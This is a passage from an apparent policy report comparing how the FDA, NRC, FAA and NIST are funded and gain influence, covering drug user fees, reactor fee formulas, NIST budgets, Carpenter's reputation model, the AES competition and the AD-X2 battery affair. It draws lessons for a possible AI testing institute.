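Drug review became much faster after 1992. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, contrasts an average of more than 29 months in 1992 with a median of 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones today. Those figures are not directly comparable, because a few very slow reviews raise an average more than a median. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), by Congress's auditor,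 then called the General Accounting Office, gives a fairer comparison, with the median for standard drugs falling from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

The Chamber credits this change directly to the fee law. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), by Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, found that the number of FDA staff mattered much more to review speed than whether fees or appropriations paid them. This suggests Congress could have achieved similar speed with ordinary appropriations. It had not done so, and the fees let it pay for more reviewers without finding the money elsewhere in the budget.

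Today's medians of 12 and 8 months equal the review goals plus the 60-day check. Decisions evidently cluster around the deadlines, and several researchers have asked whether reviewers approve some drugs too hastily to meet them.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 4.4 times as high. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to almost 28.

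FDA staff members Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple disputed the result in a 2008 letter to the journal. They challenged the data and said that the agency's own analysis did not support the finding. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They also looked at the FDA's panels of outside advisers and suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

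The link could partly reflect the drugs themselves. A difficult application takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be unfinished as the deadline approaches, and it may also be for a riskier drug. Assigning deadlines at random would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the drug, but nobody has done this.

The overall withdrawal rate changed little. The General Accounting Office found that the FDA or manufacturers had withdrawn 3.1% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000, a difference of a few drugs at most. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access under the first two fee laws saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the years lost to drugs later withdrawn was 56,000. If those figures are roughly right, the fee laws did more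 good than harm, even if deadlines caused some bad approvals.

The limits on how the FDA could spend the fees were a clearer fault. Until Congress changed the rules in 2002, the money could pay for reviewing new drugs but not for monitoring them after they went on sale. Companies wanted quick reviews and had much less reason to pay for finding problems in products they were already selling. An AI institute with similar funding could have plenty of money for tests that help a developer launch a product and very little for investigating how the product behaves afterwards.

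### Nuclear fees and a shrinking fleet

The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 required the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget from the firms it licenses. The agency charges each firm by the hour for work on its own case, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. It then divides its remaining recoverable costs among groups of licensees as annual fees. Licensees of operating power reactors pay most of these annual fees. Congress decides the total budget, and the NRC sets the fees in a rule it issues each year.

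Licensees objected to paying for activities that did not benefit them, such as help for foreign regulators, so Congress lowered the target in steps to 90% by 2005. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 replaced that percentage, starting in fiscal 2021, with a requirement that the NRC recover approximately all of its costs except those of listed activities. Taxpayers fund these activities, which include work on rules for advanced reactors. The act also limited the agency's overheads and capped the annual fee for a power reactor at its 2015 level plus inflation. The commission can waive the cap for a year if it tells Congress that the cap may compromise safety or security.

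The ADVANCE Act of 2024 went further for companies developing new types of reactor. It removed much of the NRC's overhead from the hourly rate they pay. In October 2025 that rate fell to less than half the standard one, and taxpayers cover the difference.

Annual fees have a weakness that becomes obvious when plants close. Let R be the amount that the NRC must raise from annual reactor fees and N the number of operating reactors. Each reactor then pays

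F = R / N.

The United States had 104 operating reactors in 2012 and has about 94 now. If R stays the same, the fee for each remaining reactor rises by about 11% (104/94 ≈ 1.11), although none of them has become more dangerous or needed more attention. If R is $500 million, for example, each reactor pays $4.81 million when there are 104 and $5.32 million when there are 94.

In practice R would fall a little, because ten fewer reactors need fewer inspections. But the NRC would still have to write rules, run an emergency centre and employ specialists in metal fatigue and earthquakes, and those costs hardly depend on the number of plants. An extra half a million dollars is small beside the cost of running a reactor, but it gives every owner a reason to ask Congress for a smaller regulator. Owners' complaints helped to produce the 2019 cap.

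The cap leaves the agency to deal with the shortfall. If the NRC in this example had to hold the fee at $4.81 million per reactor, 94 reactors would bring in about $452 million, which is $48 million too little. The NRC would have to cut costs, use its waiver or persuade Congress to pay the difference.

The NRC's fees don't expire every five years as the drug fees do, but the agency needs an annual appropriation to spend the money. If that appropriation lapses, it can operate for a while on unspent funds from earlier years. In the October 2013 shutdown, those funds lasted just over a week, and the NRC then sent home about nine in ten of its employees.

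### NIST and the annual budget

NIST charges customers for some of its work. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* reports fiscal 2025 income of $34 million from calibrations, tests and technical advice, and nearly $22 million from reference materials, which are samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their instruments. It also lists $113 million from other federal agencies for research and support. Calibrations and reference materials supplied only about 4% of the institute's spending, too little to keep the laboratories open, but these fees are useful evidence that outsiders value the work.

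The rest depends on a yearly political process. For fiscal 2026, the president proposed cutting NIST's budget by 28%, from $1,157 million to $832 million. Congress instead approved $1,847 million, an apparent increase of 60%. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, breaks down the total, and in June they added the proposals for fiscal 2027.

| $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
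|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Outside projects chosen by members of Congress | 0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Almost all of the increase in 2026 went to projects that members of Congress chose for outside organisations. Without those projects, NIST's budget grew by about 2%, and the extra money went to repairing its buildings. Funding for the laboratories fell by $13.25 million, or 1.5%. It had already been frozen in 2025, so inflation made the real loss larger. According to the budget submission, one year of inflation in the laboratory account comes to about $14 million, slightly more than the cut.

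Money also moved between subjects within the laboratory budget. Funding for core metrology, the science of measurement, fell from $389 million in 2025 to $332 million in 2026, while funding for AI, quantum technology and biotechnology rose from $154 million to $203 million. Appropriations let politicians steer an institute towards whatever interests them at the time. AI benefits now, but an AI institute could lose funding in the same way if their interests changed.

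For fiscal 2027 the president again proposed large cuts, including another reduction in core metrology. The House bill has a much higher total but gives the laboratories $3.8 million less than the president proposed. The Senate bill gives NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. In early December 2026 the two chambers had still not agreed, and the government was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December.

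Annual appropriations are normally late. The House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) records that the 2026 budget became law on 23 January 2026, almost four months after the fiscal year began. NIST had to plan through the autumn without knowing whether it would lose more than a quarter of its money.

The outcome for 2026 still counts in favour of appropriations. Congress rejected the deep cut by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The act also required agencies to give 45 days' notice before layoffs and restricted how freely they could move money between programmes. NIST had supporters in both parties even without a recent disaster to show why it was needed. Some of them were presumably voting for projects in their own districts, though, and the laboratory budget still shrank.

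### Stability, independence and fit to workload

The FAA has the most stable income, mainly because it can draw on both ticket taxes and general revenue. When ticket taxes collapsed in the pandemic, general revenue rose. The drug and nuclear fees are dependable from year to year because the agencies can raise rates when the number of payers falls, at least until a cap or a political backlash stops them. NIST has the least certainty, since its whole laboratory budget is debated every year. Its actual funding has changed much less than the proposals, but staff choosing between NIST and a private employer have to decide before they know what Congress will approve.

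An agency's independence depends on whom it might fear to offend. NIST needs the goodwill of the president's budget office and a majority in Congress for its budget, but not that of any company. The FDA negotiates with the firms it regulates every five years, and it can lose a large part of its drug budget if the talks or the legislation fail. The firms that pay the NRC's fees have no equivalent negotiation, so they complain to Congress. The FAA has an advantage here. Passengers pay most of the tax that funds it, at rates fixed in law, so it does not have to bargain with Boeing over its inspectors' pay.

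The FAA's income is a poor match for its safety work. A new kind of aircraft may need years of examination before it carries its first passenger, and it brings in no ticket tax during that time. The NRC charges by the hour, so its fee income rises as soon as more companies apply, but training new reviewers takes much longer. Drug fees also follow the workload reasonably well because the FDA can adjust the total for expected demand. NIST's appropriation has no such adjustment, so work on urgently needed measurements has to compete for funding with everything else in its laboratories.

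All the fee systems have kept working through quiet periods, because companies pay to obtain or keep permission to operate, whether or not the public is worried. That makes fees attractive for an institute whose founding concern might fade. But companies pay because the agency has legal power over them, and few would pay the FDA $4.7 million to review a drug if it could not keep that drug off the market.

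## Approval powers and the reputation built on them

Because companies need the FDA's approval, they pay its fees and bring it a steady supply of work and data, even when drug safety is out of the news. Approval powers bring the FAA and the NRC the same steady supply of work and data.

### One drug's path through the FDA

A company developing a new drug first asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Its application covers the drug's chemistry, the results of animal tests and the plan for the first trial, so reviewers learn which doses harmed animals, and how, before any volunteer takes the drug. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". If the company answers the objections behind a hold, the FDA aims to respond within 30 days, according to its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025.

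Trials usually have three phases. The first tests how well a small number of people tolerate the drug, the second looks for a useful dose and early signs of benefit in patients, and the third tests the drug on a larger group. The FDA receives reports of serious side effects throughout. It also meets the company between phases, normally within 70 days of a request, and can assess the design of an important trial in advance. A reviewer who handles several companies' drugs for one disease sees unpublished results from all those companies, including failures that their rivals may never hear about.

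After a company's application for approval passes the FDA's 60-day check, doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists examine it. The statisticians can rerun the company's analyses on individual patients' records. According to preliminary FDA figures, the agency approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications from fiscal 2024 on the first attempt. Companies that are turned down can correct the faults and apply again.

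The FDA continues to regulate drugs after approving them. It can require further studies if a drug has a known serious risk, as RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* explains. It also reviews new uses and manufacturing changes. In fiscal 2024 it received 73 applications for new active ingredients and biological medicines, 297 for new uses of existing drugs and 3,207 for manufacturing changes, 1,411 of which needed approval in advance.

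Manufacturing changes thus outnumbered new medicines by more than 40 to one. Reviewing them keeps the FDA's chemists familiar with how companies make their products, and gives them far more practice than they would get from examining only disasters.

### Aircraft designs and ageing reactors

The FAA's type certificate approves the design of an aircraft. The manufacturer and the agency first agree which safety rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them. The design then goes through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. New airliner types are rare and take years to certify, but major changes to an existing design need approval too. Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, flew under an amended version of a certificate from 1967.

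The NRC approved no new power reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, but it still had to make decisions about existing ones. A reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years, and since 2000 the NRC has granted renewals of up to 20 years each. Owners also ask permission to raise a reactor's power, sometimes by up to 20%. NRC staff have to study how metal, cables and concrete age before renewing a licence, and recheck the cooling systems and accident calculations before allowing a power increase. Owners apply because the extra electricity is valuable, so this work continues even when few people worry about reactors.

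### Carpenter's account of reputation

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who modelled agency closures with Lewis, thinks the legal veto explains only part of the FDA's influence. In *Reputation and Power* (2007), the draft introduction to his 2010 history of the FDA, he argued that the agency's power and reputation feed each other. Companies everywhere design their research to satisfy the FDA because it can keep their products off the world's largest drug market. People's trust in its judgement also makes it harder for politicians to interfere.

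Carpenter calls the groups that judge an agency its audiences. The FDA's audiences include the public, Congress, drug companies, scientists and doctors. They judge it on different things, so a decision that impresses one audience may annoy another. A good reputation can win an agency public support and more discretion from politicians, and it helps the agency recruit and keep good staff.

Early decisions matter a lot in this account. Congress trusted the FDA with more power after its handling of the elixir and thalidomide. The agency later gained what Carpenter calls conceptual power, the ability to define the terms others work with. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA’s Version)*, an essay on the book by a former FDA employee, gives the standard phases of drug trials as an example. The FDA wrote them into its rules, and other countries adopted much of its approach.

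The years after 2000 fit the theory less well. In 2004 the FDA was slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. The share of Americans who said the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006, according to Asterisk. Yet in 2007 Congress gave the agency power to require safety studies after approval, and the agency's workforce more than doubled between 2008 and 2019. An agency can evidently gain power while its reputation falls, at least if legislators blame a failure partly on gaps in the law.

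### Favouring large firms without capture

Large, established drug companies tend to get quicker approvals than small, new ones. Many economists and political scientists have read such patterns as signs of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler went further and recommended inferring a regulation's true purpose from who benefits from it.

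Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, tested that reasoning with a mathematical model of a regulator that cares about its reputation for safety and about pressure from patients. Large firms do better even in the basic version, where no company has any political influence.

In the model, the regulator watches harm accumulate during trials. If μ is a drug's true danger, the harm observed by time t is

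X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where z(t) is random noise and σ measures how strong it is. The regulator begins with a rough belief about μ, with variance s, and updates it as results arrive. Its remaining uncertainty after time t is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²),

which shrinks as the review goes on.

Approving a drug benefits the regulator politically, because patients want the drug, but also damages its reputation by an amount that depends on μ. Carpenter assumes that a later recall cannot repair this damage, so the regulator gains something by waiting for more data, even when a drug already looks good enough. It approves the drug once its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold, which is stricter while S(t) is large.

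Familiar firms benefit because the regulator starts with less uncertainty about them. Suppose that firms differ in how carefully they work, and set the variance of that difference at 1. After the regulator has approved M drugs from a firm, with no others under review, its uncertainty about that firm is

V = 1 / (1 + M).

A newcomer has V = 1, while a company with nine approved drugs has V = 0.1, so the regulator needs less new evidence to decide on the established company's next drug. Large firms submit more drugs, so on average they wait less. A familiar firm can get approval faster than an unknown one even if its safety record is slightly worse than average.

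The first drug for a disease also has an advantage. Suppose a disease affects 100,000 people and each new drug cures half of those whom earlier drugs did not. The first drug cures 50,000 people, the second 25,000 and the third 12,500. In the model, patients who already have a treatment stop pressing for another, so the regulator gains less from each later approval and takes longer over it. Large companies can often afford to enter a new market first, which gives them this advantage too.

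An outsider who saw only approval times could easily take these patterns for capture. Carpenter suggests several ways to tell the two apart.

| What to measure | Regulator protecting its reputation | Captured regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms' advantage after accounting for past applications | Shrinks or disappears | Remains |
| Effect of a firm's safety record | Strong | No particular prediction |
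| Advantage of the first drug for a disease | Depends on how well patients are organised | Depends on how well producers are organised |
| Effect of other drugs expected soon | Reduces the first drug's advantage | No particular prediction |

The evidence available in 2004 did not settle the matter. Earlier studies had found faster approvals for companies with more employees and for those with more applications, but the same companies tend to have both. Carpenter wrote that work to separate the two effects was still under way. Capture and familiarity can also both add to large firms' advantage. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and the historian David Moss later complained that most claims of capture come without any rigorous attempt to establish it.

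An AI institute that repeatedly tests the same few developers' systems could face a similar suspicion. It would probably work faster with companies it knew, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the speed came from experience or favouritism.

### Devices, generic drugs and tobacco

Congress has extended the FDA's approval power to new kinds of products without another mass drug poisoning. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 did follow a scandal over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. The law required approval before sale for the riskiest devices, while many others only had to be substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. To regulate devices, the FDA needed engineers as well as doctors and chemists, and it began to deal regularly with surgeons and device makers.

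In 1984 a commercial bargain simplified the approval of generic drugs. Makers of generics no longer had to repeat the original trials if they could show that their version delivered the same active ingredient in the same way. In return, the original manufacturers could recover some of the patent time they had lost to testing and review. The FDA gained a new group of companies that depended on its decisions, along with insurers and patients who wanted cheaper medicines. The new process also created an opportunity for corruption, and in 1989 several FDA employees admitted taking illegal payments from generic drug companies.

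The FDA took longer to gain authority over tobacco. It claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress granted the authority in 2009, decades after the harm from smoking had become well known. New tobacco products now need the agency's authorisation, and fees from tobacco companies pay for a separate centre and its staff. Health charities supported the law, and so did Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, whose competitors complained that the law would protect its lead.

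These extensions gave the FDA more specialists, more sources of money and more groups with a reason to defend it. The FDA now has separate fee programmes for new drugs, generics, devices and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines). All three extensions built on the agency's existing system for deciding whether a product could go on sale. They also brought new disputes, including one over flavoured vaping products that contributed to a commissioner's departure in 2026.

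### The FDA under pressure, 2025–26

After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the FDA lost thousands of employees, and political appointees became involved in decisions about individual products. Lizzy Lawrence, who covers the agency for STAT News, recalled in an interview for Tradeoffs' *As Drama at Trump’s FDA Subsides, Doubts and Damage Linger* (2026) that when Trump won, many experts expected the agency to escape serious disruption because drug companies want a stable regulator.

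Its leadership also changed repeatedly. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, reportedly in part because Trump was pressing him to approve vaping products. Kyle Diamantas replaced him temporarily, then resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). The White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent job in November, then named Sara Brenner the next acting commissioner. Some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, 2026).

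Several disputes were over who should make the FDA's decisions. In April 2025 Brenner, then a senior official at the agency, told vaccine staff to delay a decision on Novavax's Covid-19 vaccine, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). The FDA approved the vaccine the following month with new restrictions and follow-up requirements. It later refused to review a Moderna flu vaccine. Lawrence says that Vinay Prasad, the head of the FDA's vaccine division, made that decision, not career staff. The agency reversed it after pressure from the White House.

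Makary also created a programme to speed up reviews of selected drugs. Lawrence reported that the FDA was running its choice of drugs past the White House. The agency had quietly shelved the programme by November 2026, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

Senior officials had overruled FDA reviewers before. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug review centre, approved a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy against her staff's advice, but she was a long-serving FDA official. Obama's health secretary blocked the agency from making an emergency contraceptive available over the counter, and the FDA's original decision prevailed after a lawsuit. Lawrence describes that episode as a rare breach of a taboo, and the interference under Makary as constant. Richard Pazdur, who regulated cancer drugs at the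 FDA for more than 25 years, told her that political appointees were breaching the "firewall" around reviewers, and that this was a main reason he left.

These accounts come mostly from journalists and former officials, so they cannot show how often politics changed a decision. RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* reports that outside influence on approvals is hard to measure.

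Review speed is easier to measure, and it held up fairly well. The FDA met all ten of its main review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024. By 30 September 2025 it was meeting eight of ten for applications received in fiscal 2025, and it fell short in each of the other two categories because of a single late decision. The fiscal 2025 figures were preliminary, since the agency had decided only four of 30 standard applications for new active ingredients and biological medicines. In calendar year 2025 it met nearly all its deadlines for novel products, according to *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026).

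The investment bank RBC Capital Markets, however, found that the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, against an average of 4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025). The approval rate fell from about 87% to 73%. This was only one quarter, and the FDA's goals allow it to miss 10% of deadlines. Timeliness is also a poor measure of whether the decisions were right. Lawrence had found no proof by July 2026 that staff losses had harmed patients, but she noted that any harm would take a long time to appear.

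Trust in the agency fell more clearly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 59% of Americans were confident in August 2026 that the FDA was providing trustworthy public health information, down from 73% in September 2024. The share who were "very confident" fell from 23% to 11%. Most of the decline came in 2025, mainly among Democrats and people who leaned Democratic, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

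Trust in the FDA fell from 65% in June 2023 to 53% before Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary, according to polls by KFF, a health research organisation, reported in NewsNation's *Public confidence in US health agencies declines, survey says*. KFF put trust at 51% in 2026. The change in leadership therefore probably explains only part of the decline.

The public also distinguishes between an agency's staff and its leaders. In a February 2026 Annenberg poll, 67% of respondents were confident in career scientists at the FDA and two other health agencies, but only 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders, according to CIDRAP's *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA*.

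These two years are evidence that approval power helps keep an agency relevant, since companies kept applying and the FDA kept deciding despite the turmoil. But the same power made the agency more attractive to politicians, because whoever controlled its decisions could reward or punish companies. Reputation protected it less than Carpenter's account suggests. The administration reversed some of its most criticised decisions, and Lawrence thought in July that the agency was returning to normal. However, political appointees kept meeting companies that wanted decisions changed, according to BioCentury's *Continuing signs of political involvement at FDA* (2026).

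### Winning a veto in the first place

An AI institute without approval power cannot assume that it will get any in a quiet period. Both the FDA's main drug laws followed a crisis. Carpenter nevertheless gives much of the credit to the agency and its allies in Congress, who had prepared stronger laws beforehand and used each crisis to pass them. The press gave the elixir deaths limited coverage until a report that the Department of Agriculture helped write drew attention to a young girl's death. In 1962, when Senator Kefauver's bill was in trouble, his subcommittee's staff leaked the story of Frances Kelsey and thalidomide to *The Washington Post*, and the bill became law within three months.

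This preparation mattered, but so did the crises, because both bills had stalled without them. The FDA's later extensions are a poor guide for an AI institute because Congress was adding products to an existing approval system.

Aviation and nuclear regulators gained their approval powers by another route. Federal certification of aircraft began at the young industry's own request. The government had kept reactor technology to itself, so it licensed private reactors from the start. AI developers already sell advanced systems without a licence, so a law requiring approval would take away a freedom they have. They might accept such a law if customers began to demand official approval, but an institute cannot plan on that and, until it happens, has to be useful to companies that are free to ignore it.

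## How NIST stays useful without regulatory power

Since 1901, NIST has depended on companies choosing to use its work. Most do, because a measurement is of little use unless customers, suppliers and regulators accept it, and agreeing on one reference is easier than disputing every result. NIST provides that reference through calibrations, reference materials, test methods and help with writing standards.

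### From the national standard to a hospital

Suppose a hospital needs to know how much radiation its cancer treatment machine delivers. Its physicist measures the beam with a dose meter. A calibration laboratory has compared that meter with its own reference instrument, which NIST has compared with the national standard. Metrologists call this unbroken chain of comparisons traceability. Each link adds some uncertainty, and if the errors are independent, the total is

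u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²).

With uncertainties of 0.5% at NIST, 0.6% at the calibration laboratory and 1% at the hospital, the combined uncertainty is about 1.3%. Most of that comes from the hospital's measurement, but a mistake at NIST would affect every hospital in the country.

NIST's radiation standards support treatment for about a million cancer patients and mammograms for some 40 million patients, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the National Institute of Standards and Technology Physical Measurement* (2026). Federal regulations require some radiation calibrations that only NIST offers. A body without regulatory power can therefore get steady work from other agencies' rules.

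To make a certified reference material, NIST carefully measures a batch, then sells samples with a certificate giving the value and its uncertainty. If a fuel-testing laboratory gets the wrong sulphur content for a NIST sample, it knows its equipment or procedure is at fault. NIST also develops test methods so that laboratories testing the same product get comparable results.

Companies write most American technical standards themselves, through committees, and NIST staff contribute data. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) says the staff also often act as "honest brokers" when competing interests threaten to hold up a standard. NIST can do this partly because it has no product to sell.

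### How an encryption standard spread

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) shows how NIST can change what companies do without ordering them to. AES scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It replaced the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, which used 56-bit keys. By 1993 NIST's computer security staff thought the old standard was becoming vulnerable as computers grew faster. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, so an attacker trying every key would have to test nearly five thousand billion billion times as many.

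NIST opened an international competition for a new encryption standard in 1997. It published 15 designs and invited cryptographers everywhere, including the rival designers, to break them. In 1999 it reduced the field to five, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, a design by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The government approved it as a federal standard in November 2001.

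Federal agencies then needed products that used AES, which gave suppliers a reason to build it in. Anyone could use the algorithm without paying royalties, and independent laboratories could test products under a validation programme NIST had set up in 1995. Other standards bodies wrote AES into their own specifications. Many users were still slow to switch because replacing encryption systems was expensive. Private companies now use AES for bank transactions, online shopping and social media, according to NIST.

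NIST chose well and let outsiders check its choice, but government purchasing also created the first large market. If government buyers took an AI institute's test results into account, the institute could influence developers in a similar way, even without the power to block a release.

### Fire hoses, computers and collapsed buildings

The Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, was three years old when much of central Baltimore burned down in February 1904. The fire destroyed 1,526 buildings. Fire engines came by train from Washington, but their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. Seck and Evans (2004), in *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants*, explain that manufacturers had used different threads partly to protect themselves from competition. A Bureau employee found about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling across the country. When the Bureau had a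 small fire later that year, staff discovered that the hoses in its two buildings could not be joined.

Insurers and the National Fire Protection Association had called for a standard thread before the Baltimore fire, with little success. The association adopted one in 1905, using the Bureau's data, according to NIST's *History*. By 1914, only 287 of about 8,000 cities and towns had couplings that met the standard. In 1991, a fire in Oakland, California, killed 25 people. Some visiting crews again could not connect to the hydrants, which Oakland later changed. In 2004, only 18 of the 48 largest American cities had fully standard hydrants, though many fire engines carried adaptors.

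A voluntary safety standard is likely to spread slowly if it only helps in a rare disaster. A city had to pay for new hydrants immediately but might wait decades for a fire big enough to need outside help. AES users, by contrast, benefited immediately because they could exchange data with everyone else who had adopted it. Standards for preventing catastrophic AI failures could have the same problem as the hydrant standard.

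Congress and successive administrations kept giving NIST new work. It had been responsible for federal data-processing standards since 1965, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 assigned it to help protect sensitive unclassified information on government computers. In 1988 Congress, worried about foreign competition, gave the agency its current name and told it to help American manufacturers adopt new technology. After the World Trade Center collapsed in 2001, a 2002 law authorized NIST to investigate serious building failures. It recommends changes to building codes, but other bodies decide whether to adopt them. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and managing risks from AI, and later that year the government set up the American AI institute within NIST.

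These tasks vary widely, but each needed careful testers with no stake in the result. NIST was not founded in response to a crisis, but it later gained work from crises elsewhere and had its core measurement work to do between them.

### The battery additive that cost a director his job

In 1947 a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling AD-X2, a powder that he said could double or triple the life of a car battery. It was mostly sodium and magnesium sulphates. The Bureau had told the public in 1931 that battery additives did little good, and Ritchie wanted it to make an exception for his.

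The Bureau's chemists treated some cells in each battery and left the others untreated, so that age and previous use affected both groups equally. From March 1952 to May 1953 they tested 378 cells and found no worthwhile benefit, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history. The American Physical Society's article *May 1, 1953* (2024) describes one trial that followed a procedure Ritchie had said would reveal the powder's merits. Allen Astin, the Bureau's director, later testified that even Ritchie could not tell which batteries had received the powder.

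Testing for regulators took up only about 0.05% of the Bureau's budget in 1952, but an unfavourable finding could ruin a business because the Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office could use it to act against false advertising and mail fraud. Ritchie organised a letter-writing campaign that led 28 senators and a congressman to contact the Bureau. He also had many satisfied customers. NIST suggests they were satisfied because the instructions on the packet began by telling them to clean the top of the battery and its terminals, which is good maintenance with or without the powder.

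Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, took Ritchie's side. On 24 March 1953 one of his assistant secretaries asked Astin to resign. The president could dismiss the Bureau's director at will, but no previous administration had done so. A week later Weeks told a Senate committee that the Bureau was not objective enough "because they discount entirely the play of the market place".

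Scientific societies protested, and much of the press turned against Weeks. As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, and the head of its weapons work warned that losing staff would set back the country's missile programme. Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, would not agree unless Astin stayed at least temporarily. Weeks accepted this the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect. He then asked the Bureau's outside Visiting Committee for a list of possible directors, and it unanimously recommended keeping Astin. Weeks reinstated him in August. In October the Academy's reviewers called the battery testing excellent and supported the finding that AD-X2 had no merit.

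Ritchie nevertheless won most of his legal battles. The Post Office suspended its fraud order after three days and cancelled it that August. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint in 1956. The Bureau had withdrawn its publications on battery additives, apparently for good, on orders from the Commerce Department, and it eventually gave up testing commercial products.

Astin's allies therefore saved his job and the Bureau's reputation, but they could not make the government act on the finding. They also had unusual leverage, since the staff's threat to resign worked because the government badly needed their weapons research. A government that wanted a smaller AI institute might welcome resignations.

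Military funding for weapons work had made the Bureau larger and helped protect its director, but it had also drawn the Bureau away from its main job. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* recounts that the military supplied 80% of the Bureau's budget in fiscal 1952, during the Korean War, while funding for the Bureau's own measurement work was falling. After Astin's dismissal, a second committee reviewing the Bureau recommended moving the weapons projects out and rebuilding the basic programmes. Some 2,000 people transferred to military laboratories in September 1953.

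### What NIST says it is worth

NIST has commissioned regular studies of its economic impact since 1992, partly to help manage its research and partly to show budget officials what the country gets for its money. The researchers usually ask companies what a standard or test method saved them, compared with what they would have done without it. They then divide the benefits by the costs, after adjusting both for the year in which they occurred:

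B/C = Σ bₜ(1 + r)^(T − t) / Σ cₜ(1 + r)^(T − t).

Here bₜ and cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, T is the year used for comparison, and r is the yearly return the money could have earned elsewhere. At the 7% rate the White House budget office sets for such projects, a dollar spent in 1996 counts as about $4.14 in 2017. Early costs therefore count for more, which makes a high benefit-cost ratio harder to reach.

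In a summary that NIST (2009) later extended, 16 studies from 2000 to 2010 found an average benefit of $47 per dollar of cost. Five studies with returns above $100 raise that average, and the median is only $8.50. Reference materials for measuring cholesterol returned $4 per dollar, those for sulphur in fossil fuels returned $113, and work on controlling access to computer systems returned $249. NIST acknowledges that it chose projects that seemed to have affected industry, so even the median probably overstates the return on a typical project.

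The AES study by Leech and colleagues, which NIST commissioned, produced much larger figures. They depend heavily on whose benefits one counts.

| Benefits counted | Benefit per dollar of NIST's cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 74 survey respondents who reported measurable benefits | $29 | $844.5 million (valued in 1996) |
| All 169 survey respondents, by extrapolation | $70 | $8.8 billion (valued in 2017) |
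| Selected sectors of the US economy, by extrapolation | $1,976 | $250.5 billion (valued in 2017) |

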